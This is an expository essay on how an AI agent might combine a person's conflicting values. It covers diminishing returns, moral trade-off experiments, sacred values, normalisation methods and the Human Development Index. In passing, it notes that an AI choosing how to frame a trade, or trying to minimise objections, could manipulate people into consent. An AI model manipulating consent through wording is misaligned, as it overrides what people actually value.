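A compromise between happiness and freedom is easier to defend as coherent if both values already have diminishing returns for the person the agent serves. The agent is then also faithful to that person. If the person's values are linear, the agent is imposing the compromise on someone who would have preferred a more extreme outcome, although it may have other reasons to compromise, such as protection against Goodhart failure.

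Everyday experience doesn't show whether people's values have diminishing returns. A second holiday in the same year usually gives less pleasure than the first, but the person might still value every unit of pleasure equally. Armstrong's judgement that extra friendship couldn't make up for a complete lack of fun is better evidence, but it is one person's judgement about an imaginary universe.

### Compromises in a war

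In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (2022), Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues asked 1,745 American adults how a country should end a war that it is certain to win. It could keep fighting with conventional weapons, which would kill many soldiers on both sides. It could bomb enemy cities, which would kill civilians but make the enemy surrender sooner. Or it could do some of each. In one scenario, the options ranged from 6 million dead soldiers and no dead civilians to 4 million dead civilians and no dead soldiers, with three options in between. Most earlier experiments on moral dilemmas offered only the two extremes, so they couldn't show whether people would rather compromise.

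Participants answered 21 scenarios in each of two rounds. Between 2 and 7 million soldiers were at risk, and each civilian death saved between 1.17 and 7 soldiers. Fifteen of the 21 scenarios had at least one intermediate option. In one round, the civilians had opposed the war and the soldiers were conscripts. In the other, either the civilians had supported the war or the soldiers were volunteers.

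Most participants (71%) chose an intermediate option at least once. Another 21% gave the same extreme answer all 42 times, and the rest moved between the extremes. One or two compromises could be slips, but 85% of the people who compromised in a given round did so at least three times, and the average was 8.8 times out of a possible 15.

Guzmán and colleagues then used a standard from economics, the generalised axiom of revealed preference, to check whether each person's answers could have come from a single ranking of outcomes. Suppose someone could save 2 million civilians and 2 million soldiers, but instead saves 6 million soldiers and no civilians. In another scenario, the same person could save 7 million soldiers, but instead saves 2 million civilians and no soldiers. The first choice implies that the person ranks saving 6 million soldiers above saving 2 million civilians, and the second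 implies the opposite. No single ranking could produce both choices, so they violate the axiom.

A participant could commit up to 152 violations in a round, and random answers produce a median of 61, but more than 70% of participants committed none. Anyone who always gives the same extreme answer commits no violations, so the participants who compromised are the better test. About 60% of them committed none, and about 90% committed seven or fewer.

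An agent that added up lives with fixed weights would always find one of the extremes at least as good as any intermediate option. People who repeatedly and consistently choose intermediate options therefore behave as if each further life saved in a group counts for a little less than the one before. This is good evidence that many people's conflicting values have diminishing returns, at least in choices like these.

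The psychologist Joshua Greene had suggested that the emotional prohibition on harming innocent people is non-negotiable, so that nobody could weigh it against saving more lives. After the results appeared, he replied that his theory doesn't deny that people can compromise. In *Reply to Greene*, Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) answered that the theory still couldn't explain why the compromises were so consistent. Both sides accept that people can make compromise judgements, but they disagree about what produces them.

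### What the average answer hides

Guzmán and colleagues also fitted a formula to the average answers. It has the same shape as the power formula for dividing a budget among values, with *r* close to one half, which is roughly a square root. The last column below applies the fitted formula to the scenario with 6 million soldiers and 4 million civilians.

| Version of the story | Civilians' share of lives saved, if lives traded one for one | Curvature *r* | Soldiers saved in the example |
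|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians supported the war | 49% | 0.51 | 61% |
| Neither group was willing | 61% | 0.50 | 49% |
| Soldiers volunteered | 80% | 0.53 | 26% |

The relative value of the two groups changed a great deal between versions, while the curvature hardly did. But the fitted curvature doesn't show how fast the returns diminish for any one person, because an average can look like a compromise even when nobody has compromised. If half the participants saved all the soldiers and the other half saved all the civilians, the average response would be to save half of each group.

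The experiment also involved no risk, so the answers show how people trade one value against another, but not the attitude to risk that Harsanyi's theorem also requires. A person who ranks outcomes by the square root of the civilians saved plus the square root of the soldiers saved would give the same answers as someone who ranks them by the square of that sum, but the two would treat gambles differently. Suppose each could either save a million people in each group for certain, or take an even chance of saving more in each group or nobody. If both maximise the expected value of their own formula, the first person would take the gamble only if it offered more than 4 million in each group, while the second would accept anything over 2 million.

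### Spreading choices over the categories on show

Some of the compromises may have come from how the options were presented. Craig Fox, Rebecca Ratner and Daniel Lieb, in *How Subjective Grouping of Options Influences Choice and Allocation* (2005), found that people tend to spread their choices over whatever categories they are shown. For example, someone dividing £100 between charities might give £50 to animals if the form lists "people" and "animals", but closer to £33 if it lists "children", "adults" and "animals", even though they care about animals just as much in both cases.

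The war scenarios listed numbers of deaths for two groups, civilians and soldiers. Guzmán and colleagues argue that no inflexible rule could produce compromises that pass their consistency test, but at least one simple rule can. An agent with equal weights and *r* = 1 always comes as close as it can to saving half of each group. Someone who did the same without thinking about the value of the lives would therefore look perfectly consistent.

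Splitting the difference can't explain all the results. On average, participants saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them, and a smaller share when the soldiers were volunteers. An even split would not have changed in either case. Still, some of the people who compromised may have split the difference.

A further experiment could distinguish between the two explanations. The soldiers who died came equally from both countries, so researchers could list them as two groups, one for each country. If people were just spreading their choices over three categories, the share of civilians they saved would fall from about a half to about a third. If their answers reflected how much they valued the lives, regrouping the soldiers would not change that share.

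An AI system that asked someone how to divide resources among their values would face the same difficulty. If it listed happiness, beauty and freedom, the person might give a third to each. If it instead split freedom into freedom of speech, movement and religion, the person might give a fifth to each of the five items, so freedom would get three-fifths in total. The AI could then mistake the effect of its own list for a fact about how much the person values freedom.

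### From millions of lives to unfamiliar cases

The war scenarios involve huge numbers but a familiar kind of choice. Participants knew what soldiers and civilians were, and people have long argued about bombing cities. Participants had far less to go on when choosing between ordinary life and permanent contentment, or when deciding how many digital people should exist.

When neither group was willing and each civilian death saved six soldiers, the fitted formula implies saving 79% of the soldiers and 21% of the civilians. If each civilian death saved 1,000 soldiers instead, it implies saving about one civilian in 600. Some people would accept that, while others might insist on protecting many more civilians. The experiment covered only ratios between 1.17 and 7, so its answers can't show which response people would give.

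On Guzmán and colleagues' own theory, people may have no stable ranking to extend to new cases. They propose that the mind constructs a ranking for the dilemma at hand, then erases it or lets it fade from memory. They cite as evidence that 78% of participants changed some of their judgements between rounds but were mostly consistent within each one. If they are right, a participant's values may have had diminishing returns during the questions about this war without following a fixed curve that applies to other cases. Someone with underdefined preferences could therefore pass the consistency test easily.

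Even in familiar decisions, people rarely know exactly what they would sacrifice. *The Influence of Spatial Distance and Trade-Off Salience on Ethical Decision-Making* notes that real dilemmas lack the clear-cut death tolls of the war scenarios, so it is uncertain how far people make such trade-offs in ordinary life. It adds that people who recognise a decision as moral generally avoid trading values against one another, because they want to see themselves as moral.

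### Values that people refuse to trade

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has studied cases where people refuse to compromise at all. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) define a sacred value as one that a community treats as too important to compare with ordinary goods. In two of their experiments, people reacted with moral outrage to proposals to put a price on such values, and also with "cleansing", an attempt to restore their sense of their own goodness.

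Adding money to a deal can even make people like it less. Scientific American's *The Psychology of the Taboo Trade-Off* describes an experiment about Iran's nuclear programme. Some participants read about a deal in which the United States would reduce its aid to Israel and pay Iran $40 billion, while others read about a deal without the payment. Among participants who considered the programme sacred, those offered the deal with the payment supported it less and were angrier about it.

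Diminishing returns can't explain this reaction. Under any of the concave functions described earlier, an extra $40 billion might add little to a deal's value, but it would never make the deal worse. The payment seems to have changed the meaning of accepting the deal from a political concession to a sale.

Steep diminishing returns also differ from refusing to trade. Under the power formula, someone who has plenty of freedom will always give up a little of it for enough happiness. A person for whom freedom is sacred won't, however much happiness they would gain. Guzmán and colleagues describe a similar rule for their own dilemma, under which a person spares as many civilians as possible and considers soldiers only to break ties. An agent that treated someone's sacred value this way would be close to maximising that value alone.

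Such refusals may be less firm than they sound. In *Thinking the unthinkable*, Tetlock (2003) reports that people often go along with a trade they had called outrageous if someone redescribes it as routine or tragic. A tragic trade-off is one between two sacred values, such as saving one patient's life or another's. The war dilemma is a tragic trade-off because people die whichever option is chosen. Guzmán's results are therefore compatible with Tetlock's, since people may compromise between two sacred values and still refuse to sell either for money.

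Refusing to trade can also make a decision easier. Hanselmann and Tanner suggest in *Taboos and conflicts in decision making* that people who treat a value as absolute don't have to weigh it against anything. People might therefore refuse partly to avoid a difficult comparison, and they might be more flexible with an agent that had already made it.

*Sacred versus Pseudo-Sacred Values* (2017) argues that deference to sacred values must decline as the stakes rise, because nobody has the resources to support every sacred cause without limit. A hospital that called every life priceless would still have to decide which treatments to fund. But this argument depends on scarcity. An agent with vast resources might be able to honour most sacred values in full, so it would have less justification for trading them away.

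Wording effects also make consent hard to interpret. A person might reject a trade when an AI calls it a sale and accept it when the AI calls it a tragic necessity. The second answer isn't necessarily closer to what the person values, and an AI that could choose the description might get permission for almost any compromise.

### Linear values and bounded values

Psychological experiments can't test the amounts that matter most for a very powerful agent, so philosophers have examined what different values would imply at that scale. In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research organisation Forethought ask how easily a future could achieve most of the value possible under a given moral view.

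A value that is linear in resources is hard to satisfy. Using half the available resources as well as possible achieves only half the possible value, and using resources slightly wrongly can achieve far less. For example, someone who wants as much bliss as possible might see a galaxy of ordinary happy lives as nearly a waste, because the same matter and energy could have supported much more intense experiences.

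Bounded values look much easier to accommodate. Suppose an agent has a million units of resources, and friendship is worth *x*/(1 + *x*), where *x* is the amount spent on it. Spending 999 units achieves 99.9% of friendship's maximum possible value. The agent could give the remaining 99.9% of its resources to a linear value, and the person would get almost everything they wanted from both. For a person with one linear value and several bounded ones, a faithful compromise could therefore take very few resources away from the linear value.

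MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that many bounded values aren't like this. One reason is that the ceiling may apply to everything in the universe, not just to what humanity adds. Suppose other civilisations have already produced 1,000 units of a good. On the same curve, our second unit adds 99.8% as much as our first. The value is practically linear over the range we can affect, so a person who holds it would behave much like someone with a linear value.

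Another reason is that people may not let good things cancel out bad ones. Consider a future with 1,000 units of happiness and one unit of suffering. If the suffering is subtracted first, the remaining 999 units score 0.999. But if happiness and suffering each have their own ceiling and the same curve, happiness adds 0.999 and suffering subtracts 0.5, leaving about 0.5. More happiness can't make up for the loss, because happiness is already near its ceiling. Someone with this view would need a future almost free of suffering.

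People's everyday satisfaction is a poor guide to whether their values have diminishing returns. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), also by MacAskill and Moorhouse, points out that people with different values agree on goods such as health, wealth and autonomy partly because these are useful for almost any goal. A person who is already healthy may have little use for more health, yet still want ever more of what health helps them achieve. A person who values both pleasure and getting what they want could be content with moderate amounts of each today, yet have no idea how much of one should be enough to replace the other.

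Forethought also gives the example of fertility in the United States, which would now have more than a billion people if the rate had never dropped below four children per woman. From a total utilitarian perspective, which values additional happy lives linearly, smaller families have arguably caused an enormous loss of well-being. Few people seem to regard them as a disaster on that scale, which suggests that most people don't value additional lives linearly. But people may not value creating lives at all, or may never have considered the question, so the example is weak evidence for a ceiling.

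### People who want a simple morality

Armstrong accepts that some people firmly want a simple morality, not a balance of values, and will follow it to conclusions that others find absurd. A committed total utilitarian, for example, might accept the repugnant conclusion as surprising but correct. A faithful synthesis of this person's values would lie close to one value, even if their everyday reactions suggested several.

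Armstrong treats the wish for a simple morality as a preference about one's own preferences. In his proposal, such wishes raise or lower the weights of more ordinary preferences but don't automatically override them. For instance, a vague desire to live by a formal principle need not outweigh someone's strong love for a particular person.

Changing the weights may not be enough. In the earlier three-value budget, happiness had a weight of 0.45. Suppose the person wants only happiness to matter, so the agent multiplies that weight by ten.

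| Curvature *r* | Happiness before | Happiness after |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 52.6% | 99.1% |
| 1 | 45% | 89.1% |
| 2 | 39.7% | 67.5% |

At *r* = 2, almost a third of the budget still goes to values the person wanted to set aside. To be faithful to someone like this, the agent would have to reduce the curvature as well as change the weights.

Armstrong's own method might not allow this. He would let a person ask for simple preferences to count for more, but not demand that the final result be simple. He wants to limit preferences that refer to themselves, because "I want a simple moral system" is itself a simple preference and could keep increasing its own weight. A wish for complex values is also simple, so it could undermine itself. He would arrange such preferences in levels, with each one affecting only those below it. That prevents the loop, but it also restricts the committed utilitarian,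 who has the clearest preference and wants the result itself to be simple.

People can also choose extremes for reasons unrelated to their values. Guzmán and colleagues mention an earlier experiment that couldn't use economists as a comparison group, because many of them cared more about looking rational than choosing what they preferred. They picked the same extreme option every time and later admitted doing this to avoid embarrassing inconsistencies. An agent that inferred a single overriding value from their answers would have been wrong.

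The 21% who gave the same extreme answer throughout the war experiment are similarly hard to interpret. Some may have held a simple morality, while others may have wanted to finish quickly and collect their one dollar. Participants were also asked what they felt was right, which might differ from what they thought was right. For example, a utilitarian could feel drawn to a compromise but reject it on reflection.

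A better test would be to describe the extreme outcome to the person in several ways and to say what it would destroy. If they accepted it every time and were willing to live with the result, they would have a strong objection to an agent that insisted on a compromise.

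## Who sets the weights, the scales and the curvature?

People who want a compromise have rarely decided how much each value should count, what units to measure it in or how fast its returns should diminish. When they haven't, whoever builds the agent decides for them. A defender of one-value maximisation can therefore object that a compromise reflects the builder's choices more than people's values.

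### Why values have no common unit

In expected utility theory, the numbers attached to outcomes only have to reproduce someone's choices. If a function *U* does that, so does *kU* + *c* for any positive *k* and any *c*, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. The scale for each value is therefore arbitrary, even though it affects how much that value counts in a weighted sum.

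Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) give an example from population ethics in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. Halving average well-being to quadruple the population is wrong according to average utilitarianism, but not doing so is wrong according to total utilitarianism. Neither theory determines which mistake would be worse. The paper is mainly about moral theories, but it suggests that its methods might also help a government weigh human welfare against the environment.

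A case where two views agree may not settle the exchange rate between them, because different cases can give different rates. MacAskill and colleagues show this with a utilitarian, who adds up each person's well-being, and a prioritarian, who adds up the square root of each person's well-being. Both approve of raising someone's well-being from 64 to 73. The utilitarian counts this as a gain of 9 and the prioritarian as a gain of about 0.54, so the rate would be roughly 16.5 to 1. Both also approve of raising someone from 0 to 9, but there the gains are 9 and 3, so the rate would be 3 to 1.

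Gustafsson compares the problem to exchanging currencies. People can exchange pounds for yen without converting both into a master currency, so trading off values needn't require a master scale either. The difficulty is that values have no equivalent of the market that sets exchange rates.

### Range and variance

Normalisation sets an exchange rate by making some feature of the value functions equal. Range normalisation equalises the gap between each function's best and worst scores. Variance normalisation equalises the spread of the scores by dividing each function's scores by their standard deviation, the square root of the average squared distance from the mean.

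The two methods can produce different winners. In the table below, happiness and freedom have equal weights, and the freedom score is either 1 for a free life or 0 for an unfree one. The ranges are 10 for happiness and 1 for freedom, and the standard deviations are about 3.74 and 0.5.

| Plan | Happiness | Freedom | Total after range normalisation | Total after variance normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
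| A | 10 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.67 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1.20 | 2.53 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| D | 4 | 0 | 0.40 | 1.07 |

Plan B wins under range normalisation and plan A under variance normalisation. Every freedom score is at one extreme or the other, so freedom has a high variance for its range, and variance normalisation reduces its influence.

The main objection to range normalisation is that it ignores everything between the extremes. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Sophie, who could save her family by lying to a murderer at the door. She has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism whose best outcome is saving ten billion lives and whose worst is forcing ten billion people to live in agony. The other 1% is in an absolutist theory that treats all forbidden acts, including lying, as about equally wrong. If both theories are given the same range over everything Sophie could ever do, a lie is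 as bad on the absolutist theory as the ten billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one. Under range normalisation she therefore shouldn't lie, even if her credence in absolutism were only 0.000001%.

Variance normalisation avoids this, but its result depends on how the agent counts its options. Say plan A could start on a Monday or a Tuesday, which makes no difference to either value. If the agent lists these as two plans, the standard deviations change to 4.12 and 0.49. Each version of A then totals 2.43, so the agent chooses B, which totals 2.53.

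MacAskill and colleagues respond by giving each option a size. Splitting an option then splits its size too, so plan A wins again. With sizes, the agent can also normalise many values that have no ceiling, which it can't do with range normalisation. But someone has to choose the sizes, and it is hard to say how much of the space of possible futures a world of digital minds should take up.

One argument for variance normalisation starts from the principle of "equal say", that theories with equal credence should have equal influence. A theory that scores every option the same has no influence, so another theory's influence can be measured by its distance from the nearest theory of that kind. If each theory's scores are the coordinates of a point, this distance is proportional to the standard deviation of the scores, so equal influence means equal variance. A second argument starts from complete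 uncertainty about which theories the agent believes. Under variance normalisation, a tiny increase in the agent's credence in any theory improves the expected result by that theory's own standard, and the improvement is the same size for every theory.

These arguments are less decisive than they look. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also derive range normalisation from reasonable assumptions, along with two methods that use other measures of spread, and they prefer variance only tentatively. Armstrong, who worked on the problem with the three of them, writes in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that the search for a principled method failed in a certain sense, because no candidate clearly stood out.

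Equal influence is also a doubtful goal for one person's values. MacAskill and colleagues defend it only where there is no fact about how two theories compare. If a person would give up a lot of comfort for a little freedom, that is already a fact about how the two values compare, and giving them equal influence would override it.

### Which outcomes set the scale

Both methods also require a decision about which outcomes to include. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, Jason is hiring one of three applicants. He has 30% credence in a moral view that ranks them A-B-C, 30% in one that ranks them B-C-A and 40% in one that ranks them C-A-B. If each view scores its candidates 1, 0.5 and 0, C wins with 0.55. If A withdraws and the scores are rescaled, each view gives its preferred candidate 1 and the other 0, so B beats C by 0.6 to 0.4, although nothing about B or C has changed.

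MacAskill and colleagues tentatively accept this result and favour rescaling for every decision, partly because nobody can compare an option with everything conceivable. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord favour a single scale for all the decisions the agent might face, because rescaling each time can lead the agent to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The two works share two authors, so even specialists who agree about variance can disagree about how to apply it.

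Even a permanent scale depends on how much power is assumed when it is set. For example, a person might control one unit of resources, while an AI will control a million on their behalf. Happiness rises in proportion to the amount spent on it, and friendship is worth *x*/(1 + *x*), where *x* is the amount spent on friendship. The AI gives happiness and friendship equal weights after range normalisation.

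| Range based on | Units spent on friendship | Share of friendship's maximum value |
|---|---|---|
| What the person could do | 0.41 | 29% |
| What the AI could do | 999 | 99.9% |

Basing the scale on the AI's power makes each unit of happiness count for much less, because a million units now fill the range that one filled before. The person's values are the same in both rows.

### Splitting a value in two

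How we count values matters, as does how we count options. In the three-value budget, freedom had a weight of 40%. Suppose it turns out to consist of political freedom and personal freedom, each with a weight of 20% and each needing its own spending. The table gives the shares of happiness, beauty and freedom, with the two kinds of freedom added together.

| Rule | Before the split | After the split |
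|---|---|---|
| *r* = 1/2 | 52.6 / 5.8 / 41.6 | 66.4 / 7.4 / 26.2 |
| *r* = 1 | 45 / 15 / 40 | 45 / 15 / 40 |
| *r* = 2 | 39.7 / 22.9 / 37.4 | 34.4 / 19.8 / 45.8 |
| Equal shares | 33.3 / 33.3 / 33.3 | 25 / 25 / 50 |

Each share is proportional to *w*^(1/*r*), so the two halves together are proportional to

2 × (*w*/2)^(1/*r*) = 2^(1 − 1/*r*) × *w*^(1/*r*).

The factor 2^(1 − 1/*r*) is one half at *r* = 1/2, about 1.41 at *r* = 2 and close to 2 when *r* is very large. It equals 1 only at *r* = 1, the logarithmic case, where shares are proportional to the weights, so two halves of a weight together get the same share as the whole.

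Someone who wants more spent on freedom should describe it as one value if *r* is below 1, and divide it into as many parts as possible if *r* is above 1. People tend to spread their choices over the categories on a list, and an agent that gives equal shares would make that habit a rule.

The splitting problem arises only if the parts need separate spending. If the same spending served both kinds of freedom equally, their half-weights would add up to the original 40% at any *r*. The logarithm also prevents the problem only if the agent divides the weight along with the value. An agent that gave every item on its list the same weight would move from a third for each value to 50% for freedom and 25% for each of the other two, even at *r* = 1.

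A commenter on *best utility normalisation method to date* considered another way of setting scales, which measures each utility function against the action that results from combining them all. The commenter expected this to make double-counting worse, and hoped for a version that gave the same result however the functions were grouped.

### The Human Development Index

The choice of curvature has already caused a public dispute. The United Nations Development Programme's Human Development Index combines life expectancy, schooling and income per head into one score for each country. Until 2010, it used the ordinary average of three scores between 0 and 1. It then switched to the geometric mean, the *r* = 1 rule with equal weights, so that a high score on one dimension would make up less for a low score on another. A country with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 gets 0.70 by the ordinary average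 and about 0.62 by the geometric mean.

The economist Martin Ravallion, then at the World Bank, calculated how much extra annual income per head would raise a country's score under the new formula as much as one more year of life expectancy. It was about 50 cents in Zimbabwe and almost $9,000 in Qatar. A poor country whose health system collapsed could therefore improve its score with slight economic growth. In Zimbabwe, where annual income was $176 per head, growth of 0.3% would have made up for losing a year of life expectancy.

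The 2010 index scored life expectancy *L* as (*L* − 20)/63.2, and income *y* as the logarithm of *y*/163 divided by a constant. Under the geometric mean, a year of life is therefore worth

*y* · ln(*y*/163) / (*L* − 20)

dollars. The same scores can be combined with other curvatures for comparison.

| Rule for combining the scores | Zimbabwe | Qatar |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (*r* = 0) | $18 | $8,200 |
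| Sum of square roots (*r* = 1/2) | $3 | $8,500 |
| Geometric mean (*r* = 1) | $0.50 | $8,800 |

The figures were already far apart under the ordinary average, because the income score is logarithmic. The geometric mean added further diminishing returns and made the zero point important. Zimbabwe's income was just above the $163 that counted as zero, so its income score was tiny and any increase in income counted for a great deal. With a zero of $100, which the index adopted the following year, Zimbabwe's figure would have been about $3.70. That $63 shift would have changed the figure about as much as switching from the geometric mean to square roots.

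Jeni Klugman and others who had worked on the 2010 report defended the index as a measure of people's capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be, rather than a measure of welfare for governments to maximise. On this view, the dollar figures differ because an extra dollar does much more for people in a poor country, not because poor people's lives count for less.

This answers part of the complaint, because a dollar does buy more in Zimbabwe and converting years into dollars exaggerates the difference between the countries. But an extra year of life expectancy also added fewer points to Zimbabwe's score than to Qatar's, about 0.002 against 0.005, whereas under the ordinary average it would have added the same to both. The defence doesn't help an agent that does maximise its formula, since that agent would make the trades Ravallion objected to.

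Ravallion argued that a different formula could have kept diminishing returns and avoided most of these results. His calculation also shows how to check a curvature before using it, by working out the trade-offs it implies. This helps because few people have an opinion about whether *r* should be 1/2 or 1, but many would have an opinion about valuing a year of life at 50 cents.

### Choosing one winner is arbitrary too

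An agent that follows one value needs no curvature, but it still has to choose the value. If it uses the weights to choose, its choice depends on the same uncertain numbers as a compromise does, and small changes in those numbers can affect it much more than they affect a compromise. The table compares the earlier swap of the weights on happiness and freedom with two other changes, and shows how much of the three-value budget each moves to a different value.

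| Change | Value with the largest weight | Plain weighted sum | *r* = 1/2 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the weights of happiness (0.45) and freedom (0.40) | 100% | 100% | 11% | 5% | 2% |
| Record freedom in numbers 20% larger | 0% | 100% | 4% | 0% | 2% |
| Split happiness into two equal parts | 100% | 100% | 17% | 0% | 9% |

The largest weights in these figures are close together, which is the worst case for an agent that follows only the largest. If happiness had a weight of 0.80, lowering it to 0.75 would change nothing for that agent, but at *r* = 1 it would still move 5% of the budget. Followers of Sidgwick avoid this problem because they argue that happiness is the only good, so they don't need weights of 45 and 40.

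A complete reversal may also be less harmful than it seems. If the person's values are linear and the weights are right, giving everything to freedom instead of happiness scores 0.40 instead of 0.45, a loss of 11%. The reversal is a disaster only if losing nearly all of one value is much worse than the weights imply, as it is when returns diminish steeply. So the sensitivity of one-value maximisation is a strong objection only for someone who already wants several values partly satisfied.

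### Asking the person

Armstrong answers the charge of arbitrariness by basing these choices on the person's own trade-offs. He first proposed a weighted sum, and later a smooth minimum for preferences about one's own identity. In *Relative exchange rate between preferences* (2019), he explains that both were attempts to describe how people trade their preferences against each other. Ideally, the AI would learn this from the person rather than have it decided in advance. It would find out what exchange rates the person actually uses, in different situations and with each preference more or less satisfied, then fit a general formula to them.

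He connects this to the political theorist Brian Barry's suggestion that trading fairness against efficiency could be like swapping grapes for potatoes. Economists describe such swaps with curves that join equally good combinations, and the shape of the curve shows how fast the returns diminish.

With the power formula, two answers from a person are enough to set the weights and the curvature, *r*. Suppose that someone with equal amounts of happiness and freedom would swap them one for one, which implies equal weights. The AI then asks about a situation with four times as much happiness as freedom, where a unit of freedom is worth 4^*r* units of happiness. Someone who would give up at most 2 units of happiness for it has *r* = 1/2, someone who would give up 4 has *r* = 1, and someone who would give up 16 has *r* = 2. No separate normalisation is needed, because the answers already give the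 exchange rate.

If further answers don't fit the curve, the AI has to decide whether they are mistakes or evidence for a different formula. Armstrong expects it to follow the general trend and smooth out much of the noise. He would also let the person's general principles constrain the formula in extreme cases, such as those in population ethics. But a principle and an exchange rate can conflict, and then the AI needs to know how much weight to give each.

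The larger difficulty is that the AI needs exchange rates between values for situations far from the person's own, where their underdefined preferences don't supply them. *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* gives the example of someone who has never thought about liposuction. They will oppose it if it is first described as a way for lazy people to cheat, but won't mind it if it is presented as a way for efficient people to optimise.

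Armstrong proposes averaging the person's later opinions over possible futures in which they think about the question without undue influence. Whoever decides which futures count, and how likely each one is, therefore sets the weight. Armstrong calls these definitions vitally important and admits he hasn't worked them out.

In the same essay, people's values can change the method. A person could approve or disapprove of different ways of combining their values, and the AI would take this into account. But it would also need a method for combining those opinions. A person might give 55% of their support to maximising happiness alone and 45% to the *r* = 1 compromise. If the AI follows the method with more support, happiness gets the whole budget. If it mixes the two methods in proportion to their support, happiness gets 75%, beauty 7% and freedom 18%. Asking the person how to combine these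 opinions would raise the same question about their answers.

Armstrong stops the regress by starting with his own default method and letting the person's views adjust it. He doubts that many people have strong intuitions about the right method, and suspects that those who do mostly want to help a particular value win. If so, an AI that counted their opinions about method would give that value extra weight by counting their support for it twice.

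Preferences about other preferences can also form loops. Take two preferences with a weight of 1 each, where each implies that the other should count for 1 less. Any pair of weights that adds up to 1 satisfies both conditions, so the person's preferences don't determine the weights. Armstrong's rule is to process the preferences in every possible order, letting each one affect only those after it, and then average the results. Whichever comes first keeps its weight of 1 and reduces the other to 0, so each averages 0.5. This is a sensible way to break the tie, but it is Armstrong's choice rather than the person's.

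Some people would reject any answer the AI computed, just because they dislike being told what they want. Armstrong suggests that if they would object equally to every answer, the AI may as well ignore the objection, but if they would object less to some answers, it can take that into account. But an AI that tries to reduce objections has a reason to choose the most persuasive wording.
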